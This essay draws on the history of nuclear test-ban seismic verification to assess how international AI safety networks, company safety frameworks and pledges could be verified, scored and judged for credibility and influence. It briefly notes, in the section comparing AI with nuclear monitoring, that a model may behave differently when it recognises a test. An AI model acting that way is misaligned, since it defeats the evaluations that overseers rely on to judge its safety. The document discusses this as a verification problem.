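Politics still determined how quickly the work advanced. In March 1986 some delegations insisted that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought this lay outside its technical duties. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic monitoring institute, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recall that the Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to move in small steps. That July the Soviet ambassador proposed a much wider exchange of seismic waveforms, and Soviet experts began to attend workshops outside Geneva again. Ringdal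 and colleagues attribute the change to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before. The scientists probably did not cause the change, but when it came they had a tested design that was ready to expand.

Negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, and the diplomats adopted much of the group's plan for the third trial. They chose the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations largely from those in the trial, and its 120 auxiliary stations with only slight changes to the group's list. The full system has 321 stations, including those that detect sound in the air and oceans or collect radioactive material. The United States paid for the trial's data centre, at an estimated $30 million a year, and gave the software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

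Russia wanted the network to be fair as well as accurate. In January 1996 its delegates complained that the stations would monitor Russia's Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed to add a primary station about 250 km from the Nevada site and to upgrade one in Kazakhstan, near the Chinese border. Even accurate American evaluations invite the same complaint when they single out Chinese AI models.

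Years of joint work did not ensure that states would accept the treaty. India had sent an expert to the group's first session, but it refused to have any stations on its territory listed and voted against the treaty in September 1996. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. According to NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 187 states have signed, but the treaty is not in force because some of the states that must ratify it have not. More than 300 stations are already operating.

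Console, Ringdal and Mykkeltveit all took part in the group, so they have reason to judge it favorably. But the trial network closely matches the treaty network, which is good evidence of the group's influence, and few of the AI bodies can show anything similar.

### Why shared recordings mattered more than shared conclusions

The four data centres in the 1991 trial often reached different results. All four had found only about 40% of the events in the final lists, and at least three had found 60%, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). If the centres had exchanged only their conclusions, governments would have had four competing lists and little basis for choosing between them. Because the centres could request waveforms, their analysts went back to the recordings and found several hundred more signals.

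Conclusions also depend on assumptions that readers may not see. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the American government called Soviet violations "likely". Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, *q* kilotons, from

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *correction*,

where *A* and *B* come from earlier tests and the correction allows for the rock under the test site. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the older, cooler rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Suppose that *B* is 0.8 and an American analyst leaves out a correction of 0.3 for Kazakhstan. The estimate will be too high by a factor of

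10^(0.3/0.8) ≈ 2.4,

so a legal test of 100 kilotons will look like an illegal one of about 240. Something similar happened with an American explosion in Alaska in 1965. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that its size was 80 kilotons but that the Nevada formula gave 300.

A government needs the recordings, not just the figure of 240, to find the mistake and apply its own correction or try another method. Norwegian scientists measured a different type of wave, which gave steadier estimates for the Soviet site. In 1988 they used it to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion about 4,000 km away, and their result was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy over Soviet tests then ended.

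Van der Vink and Paine blame the length of the dispute on American administrations that opposed a test ban and exaggerated the scientific uncertainty. Their account is partisan, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that campaigned for a ban. However, the delay in exchanging data for working out the correction supports it. The two governments had agreed to exchange the data once they ratified the 1974 treaty, but the United States put off ratification, and the exchange did not take place until 1988.

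The two sides had argued over the same seismic readings in 1959, so raw data alone could not produce agreement. By the 1990s their scientists also had common formats, tested procedures and years of practice analysing earthquakes. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, the Vienna centre sends member states both the recordings and its analysis, but each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A suspicious government therefore does not have to take the word of a rival or an international official, though a country with few seismologists may have to rely on somebody else's judgement.

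### Instruments near each other's test sites

Private American scientists got closer to the Soviet nuclear test site than their government had. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement for NRDC, wanted to show that governments could no longer refuse a test ban on the grounds that it was too hard to verify.

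The work went quickly. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recalls that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American and Soviet scientists opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July and had three running by the end of August, each about 200 km from the test site. Only the American side was private, since the academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, had obtained his government's approval within six days of the proposal.

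The project began while the Soviet Union had suspended its tests. After testing resumed in February 1987, Soviet officials sealed the instruments a few days before each explosion, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project aimed to show how to detect secret tests, and the Americans now received advance notice of Soviet ones. The stations could still record earthquakes and American explosions, which helped scientists work out the correction for Kazakh rock. However, a host that can switch off the instruments can also prevent its rival from recording a test.

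Washington was less welcoming and would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the American government's preferred measuring method. Moscow refused these terms, so the Soviet scientists spent up to seven days in California and helped choose the sites from maps, slides and rock samples.

Allowing foreign instruments so close was a fairly credible signal, since a government that planned secret tests there would have had more to lose. It may also have made official cooperation easier. In August and September 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* called the cooperation unprecedented. But Washington had been pressing for its own measuring method before the NRDC stations opened,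 so the private project does not fully explain the official cooperation.

### Pugwash, IIASA and the weapons laboratories

The Pugwash conferences, which began in Canada in 1957, brought scientists from both blocs together for private talks on nuclear weapons. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic seismic stations. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy a few of them that December, but the governments still could not agree on inspections. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and similar contacts with helping persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defences in 1972. Sceptics reply that those defences were also expensive and worked poorly, so Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit them. The Soviet participants also needed their government's permission to attend, which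 makes it hard to tell whether they were influencing official policy or conveying it.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded near Vienna in 1972, brought researchers from both blocs together to work on less sensitive subjects, such as energy and pollution. European governments used its computer model of acid rain to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions in 1994. The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė argues in *The Power of Systems* (2016) that the institute also changed how Soviet experts thought about governing. In 1984 Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne showed that the results of its best-known energy study were largely determined by the assumptions fed into the models, so the forecasts were unsound even though Eastern and Western researchers had agreed on them. The institute was also politically fragile, and the Reagan administration ended government funding for American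 membership in the early 1980s.

American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in early 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. Their scientists ran joint experiments and then improved the protection of Russian plutonium and enriched uranium. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, attributes much of this access to trust built through the joint science. However, the Russian laboratories badly needed money and the United States was paying, so the exchanges are weak evidence about rivals of equal strength. Most of the cooperation had ended by 2014. A smaller exchange with Chinese laboratories, which began in 1994, collapsed within about five years when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing weapon designs.

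### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some researchers think nuclear arms control is a useful guide for AI. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than some of the checks that nuclear rivals managed. Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, much as the seismologists did, so that governments can extend it quickly once they want a treaty. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, rejected the comparison with weapons in 2018 and argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine. If so, rivals will find it much harder to agree on what to watch for, because the same computers and methods serve both harmless and dangerous ends.

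The greatest difference is what outsiders can detect. In December 1988 a Norwegian station detected a Soviet explosion of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Training a model emits no such signal. Satellites can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Useful measurements would have to be taken inside the building with the owner's consent, like those from the stations that Soviet officials could seal. Finished open-weight models fit the comparison better because each rival can run its own copy and read the results directly, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

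Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so they could promise to open or close the sites. They cannot make such a promise alone about most frontier AI models, which private companies own. NRDC's project suggests that private bodies can sometimes act before governments do, but also that a government can stop them with a visa rule. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, whereas an earthquake recording revealed very little about how to build a bomb.

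More than six years passed between the group's first two trials, which would be far too long a gap for tests of frontier models. Seismologists also had to adapt, and Console notes that the data flow rose from telex messages in the 1970s to 36 gigabytes a day. But a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard now as it did in 1976, so old recordings keep their value and old methods can be improved instead of replaced, while few AI tests stay useful that long. AI institutes could copy the parts of the seismologists' work that change slowly, such as common formats for logs, rules for requesting full transcripts, and regular practice on harmless tasks.

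## Judging whether a network is credible and has influence

The seismologists' influence is fairly easy to judge, because anyone can compare their list of stations with the one in the treaty. Few AI networks have left such clear evidence. They mostly publish advice, and a government that follows advice rarely records why. Anyone judging a network also has to assess its credibility and influence separately. Officials may believe a report and do nothing about it, or they may disbelieve a report but cite it because it supports what they already wanted to do.

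### Six steps

| Step | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the network promised | Founding texts, work plans, statements from meetings | Nobody can score a vague promise, and members may stop mentioning the ones they have dropped |
| 2. Check which outputs exist | The outputs themselves; official progress reports | Members write the progress reports and choose what to include |
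| 3. Check their quality | Published methods, repeated tests, outside reviews, expert surveys | A survey may measure how famous a body is, and reviewers often know the writers |
| 4. Look for use by members | Citations in laws and standards; companies' safety frameworks | A government may cite a report to justify a decision it has already made |
| 5. Look for use by the rival | The rival's laws and standards; statements by its officials; tests that its laboratories repeat | Two countries may have borrowed from the same earlier research, and officials praise or attack a body for diplomatic reasons |
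| 6. Ask whether it would have happened anyway | Dates, early drafts, comparison with those who did not take part | The answer is always an estimate |

Marking each output as delivered, missing or not yet due helps with the first two steps. The UN scientific panel has delivered its preliminary report, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. WAICO's founding agreement was not yet in force in late November 2026, so nearly everything WAICO has promised is not yet due. The network of institutes delivered its guide to good practice early. It has run no joint tests since July 2025, but these were optional, so they do not count as missing.

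A report's quality depends partly on how recent its evidence is. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so its account of what models can do is now at least a year old. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) calls the previous edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. This praise is useful, but it comes from within machine learning and doesn't show what a ministry in Beijing thinks of the report.

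A survey could measure credibility more directly. Researchers would show the same finding to two groups of officials and tell only one group which network had published it. Suppose that 70% of officials believe the finding without the name and 45% believe it with the name. Naming the network would then have lowered belief by 25 percentage points. With 100 officials in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points either way, so the effect would be clear. The researchers would need to run the survey in both countries, since the same name might raise belief among officials in London but lower it among officials in Beijing.

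### Whether companies kept their promises

The easiest summit promise to check is the AI companies' Seoul pledge to publish risk frameworks before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 16 companies that made the promise in Seoul and four that joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

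A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Like governments in the Seoul Statement, many companies kept discretion by using phrases such as "as appropriate". Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

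Aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules, so the standard is hard for a young industry to meet. But a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 51%, which suggests that most could do better now. Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies' conduct matched pledges dating from 2023. The pledges did not come from an international network, but the method would suit one. The researchers divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges, and scored every company on all of them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights,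 the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence from the company itself. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would therefore look as if it had broken its word. The researchers also stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent. It grades companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks and information sharing, with the help of an independent review panel.

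None of these scores shows that a promise changed what a company did. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and they may have signed because they were already doing much of the work. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, scoring both groups before and after the pledge. For example, if signatories rose from 30% to 53% over two years and the others from 25% to 40%, the signatories would have gained 23 points and the others 15. The pledge would then account for about 8 points, provided that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

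The dates also limit how much credit the Seoul summit deserves. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, according to METR, two months before the first summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The summit can therefore explain at most nine of the 12 frameworks. The network of institutes cannot explain the Seoul commitments, because it launched six months after them.

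Some of these promises now have legal force. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. The summit probably helped make frameworks normal before legislators required them, but legislators could also have copied the idea directly from the companies.

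### Signs of use in law

There is some evidence that legislators have used the International AI Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues record that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on it and on the state's own report on frontier AI, though the state's report may have been the more important source. California was using the international report while the federal government was moving away from it, so anyone assessing the report's influence should not treat the United States as a single audience.

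Evidence from China would matter more. According to the same summary, participants in a closed discussion in July 2026 said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how officials there track risks. If this is right, it is the best sign so far that a shared assessment has influenced a rival of the countries that lead it. But the speakers are anonymous, and the summary does not identify a law or a clause. The categories are also broad enough that Chinese lawyers could have come up with them independently, and China's technical standard covered some of the same dangers before Bengio's team published the report's interim version.

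A little probability shows how much such a match is worth. Let *p* be the judge's estimate, before seeing the match, that the report influenced the law. Let *a* be the chance of the match if it did, and *b* the chance if it did not. After seeing the match, the estimate should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose *p* is 30%. Broad categories might match 90% of the time if the report influenced the law and 50% of the time if it did not, so a match would raise the estimate only to 44%. An unusual phrase that only the report uses might appear in the law 50% of the time with influence but 2% of the time without it. Finding that phrase would raise the estimate to 91%.

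Anyone judging a network's influence should therefore find the Chinese clause, date the first draft that contains it and look for distinctive wording. Knowing who advised the drafters would also help. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was China's nominee to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and a link between a nominee and the drafting would be good evidence. Even then, the change might have another cause. Participants in the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing human-level AI, or whether recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds. If Beijing tightened its rules just after both a new report and an alarming new model, the timing alone would not show which prompted the change.

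Statements by a rival's officials and scholars are easier to find but usually weaker evidence. Fudan University published a commentary on the UN panel's report, which introduced the panel's two Chinese members, Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. The commentary shows that Chinese scholars noticed the report. It would be stronger evidence if a ministry cited a finding it had reason to dislike, such as the panel's warning about the misuse of open-weight models.

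### How much computing power each body covers

People often judge a network by how many states belong to it, but a few countries have most of the computers that can train a frontier model. The United Nations panel's split of the largest AI clusters' computing power (75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere) is for 2025 and goes by where the machines are. Since the 10% isn't broken down by country, a body's share can only be given as a range. If its members have a fraction *r* of that 10%, the share is

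- 75 + 10*r* for a body with the United States but not China
- 15 + 10*r* for a body with China but not the United States
- 90 + 10*r* for a body with both.

The fraction *r* lies between 0 and 1. The panel also counts the notable AI models that institutions produced in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China and 13 elsewhere. The same method gives a second set of ranges.

| Members | Share of computing power | Share of notable models |
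|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | 75–85% | 55–67% |
| States that nominated advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report | 15–25% | 33–45% |
| WAICO | 15–25% | 33–45% |
| US-China channel | 90% | 88% |

The channel has no range because it has no other members. WAICO is probably near the bottom of its range, since Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU countries are outside it. The states that nominated advisers include all of these except some EU countries, so that group is probably near the top of its range. The group would have been at 90% or more for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, because both the United States and China backed it, but one government's decision cut the figure to a quarter at most.

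How influential a network appears depends on the measure used. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 states then in WAICO had nearly half of the world's population and territory. That makes WAICO important for deciding who benefits from AI, but its members have a far smaller share of the equipment used to build frontier models.

The underlying figures are also rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split between the United States and China, and its data is probably the panel's source. That data covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Some machines are hard to count because their owners hide them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* analyzes trade data that is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China's share may also fall, because Epoch AI expects Huawei,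 China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

A network can cover a large share of AI development without its member governments controlling that development. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, and their governments do not decide what most of them build. The location of a data centre does not show who uses it either. One in Malaysia counts towards WAICO's share even if an American company owns it and rents it to a Chinese customer. Membership also does not oblige a government to act on what a network finds.

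The gap can be large. Suppose that the network covers 80% of computing power, that developers with three-quarters of this let an institute test their models, and that the institutes manage to test half of those developers' new models before release. If computing power is spread evenly across the models, pre-release tests reach

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30%

of the total, and the developers can still ignore the results. The US-China channel has the highest figure in the table, but it does not test anything.

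### Marks from Washington and Beijing

Fort gave each possible group of standard-setters a single mark for legitimacy. That hides the difference that matters most between rivals, so the tables below score four bodies twice, once as the Trump administration might see them at the end of 2026 and once as the Chinese government might. The marks are based on the author's judgement, not a survey of officials. They are 0 (fails), 1 (weak), 2 (adequate) and 3 (strong).

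**As Washington might see them**

| Body | Credibility | Legitimacy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | 3: American testers compared code with their partners and found why scores differed | 2: the United States is a founding member, though Britain coordinates | 2: its guide builds on an American draft but leaves out tests for cyberattacks |
| International AI Safety Report | 2: scientists at American universities helped write it, but the White House science adviser dismisses worry about existential risk | 1: the United States nominated nobody in 2026, and Britain houses most of the secretariat | 1: the administration cares more about adoption and its lead over China than about the risks covered |
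| UN scientific panel | 1: it has two American members, but the UN does not publish members' interests, and one member founded Alibaba Cloud | 0: the United States voted against the panel and disputes the UN's mandate | 1: it leaves out military AI, and much of its report deals with unequal access |
| WAICO | 0: it has no findings that American engineers could check | 0: China proposed it and hosts it | 1: officials may want to know who joins, but it offers them no evidence on risk |

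**As Beijing might see them**

| Body | Credibility | Legitimacy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | 2: Chinese laboratories could repeat some of its tests, though it did not name every model | 0: China has no seat and no say in what the members test | 2: Chinese testers could use its guide, and would need to know it for any exchange on test methods |
| International AI Safety Report | 2: two Tsinghua scientists are senior advisers, and readers can trace the sources | 2: China has a nominee, but Chinese institutions have almost no part in the drafting | 2: its risk categories reportedly appear in Chinese law |
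| UN scientific panel | 2: Chinese and American scientists have equal numbers, but members' interests are private for both | 3: China voted for the panel and wants the UN to lead | 2: it covers access and capacity, which Beijing stresses, but not military AI |
| WAICO | 1: Beijing would probably trust its staff, but there are no findings yet to believe | 3: China proposed it, hosts it and ratified first | 1: it serves Chinese diplomacy but has no programme for testing models |

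Adding up the marks would be a mistake. If Cash and colleagues are right that advice has to pass a threshold on all three tests, the lowest mark matters most. With the threshold at 2, only the network passes in Washington, and only the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel pass in Beijing, so no body passes in both.

Some of these results would change if a single mark changed. A reader who thinks the American government relies almost entirely on its own classified tests might give the network a 1 for relevance, and then nothing would pass in Washington. The marks also go out of date when governments change. In January 2025 the United States still had a place on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, so the report would have scored at least a 2 for legitimacy in Washington. That mark has since fallen, for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of the science.

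### Common errors

A meeting counts as a result only if it led to something participants can name, such as a test, a shared definition or a rule change. Many accounts of these networks count the meetings themselves as results. Tanner and colleagues report that officials announced the Shanghai AI conference of July 2026 would have more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums, but those figures measure how much work the organisers did.

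Signing a summit statement also does not necessarily mean that a government accepts the evidence on AI risk. China signed at the first summit, stayed out at the second and signed at the third, while the United States signed at the first two and refused at the third. Either government is unlikely to have changed its mind about the evidence that often. The guest list, the wording and, in the American case, the president did change between summits.

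The last error is to credit a network with something that one or two members did on their own. Britain's institute got access to Anthropic's Mythos model by itself, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without the other eight members. Anyone who counts either as the network's work has to show what membership contributed, such as a method that came out of the joint tests. For the same reason, it is unfair to blame the network for what one member does alone, such as the American centre's reported silence on leading models.
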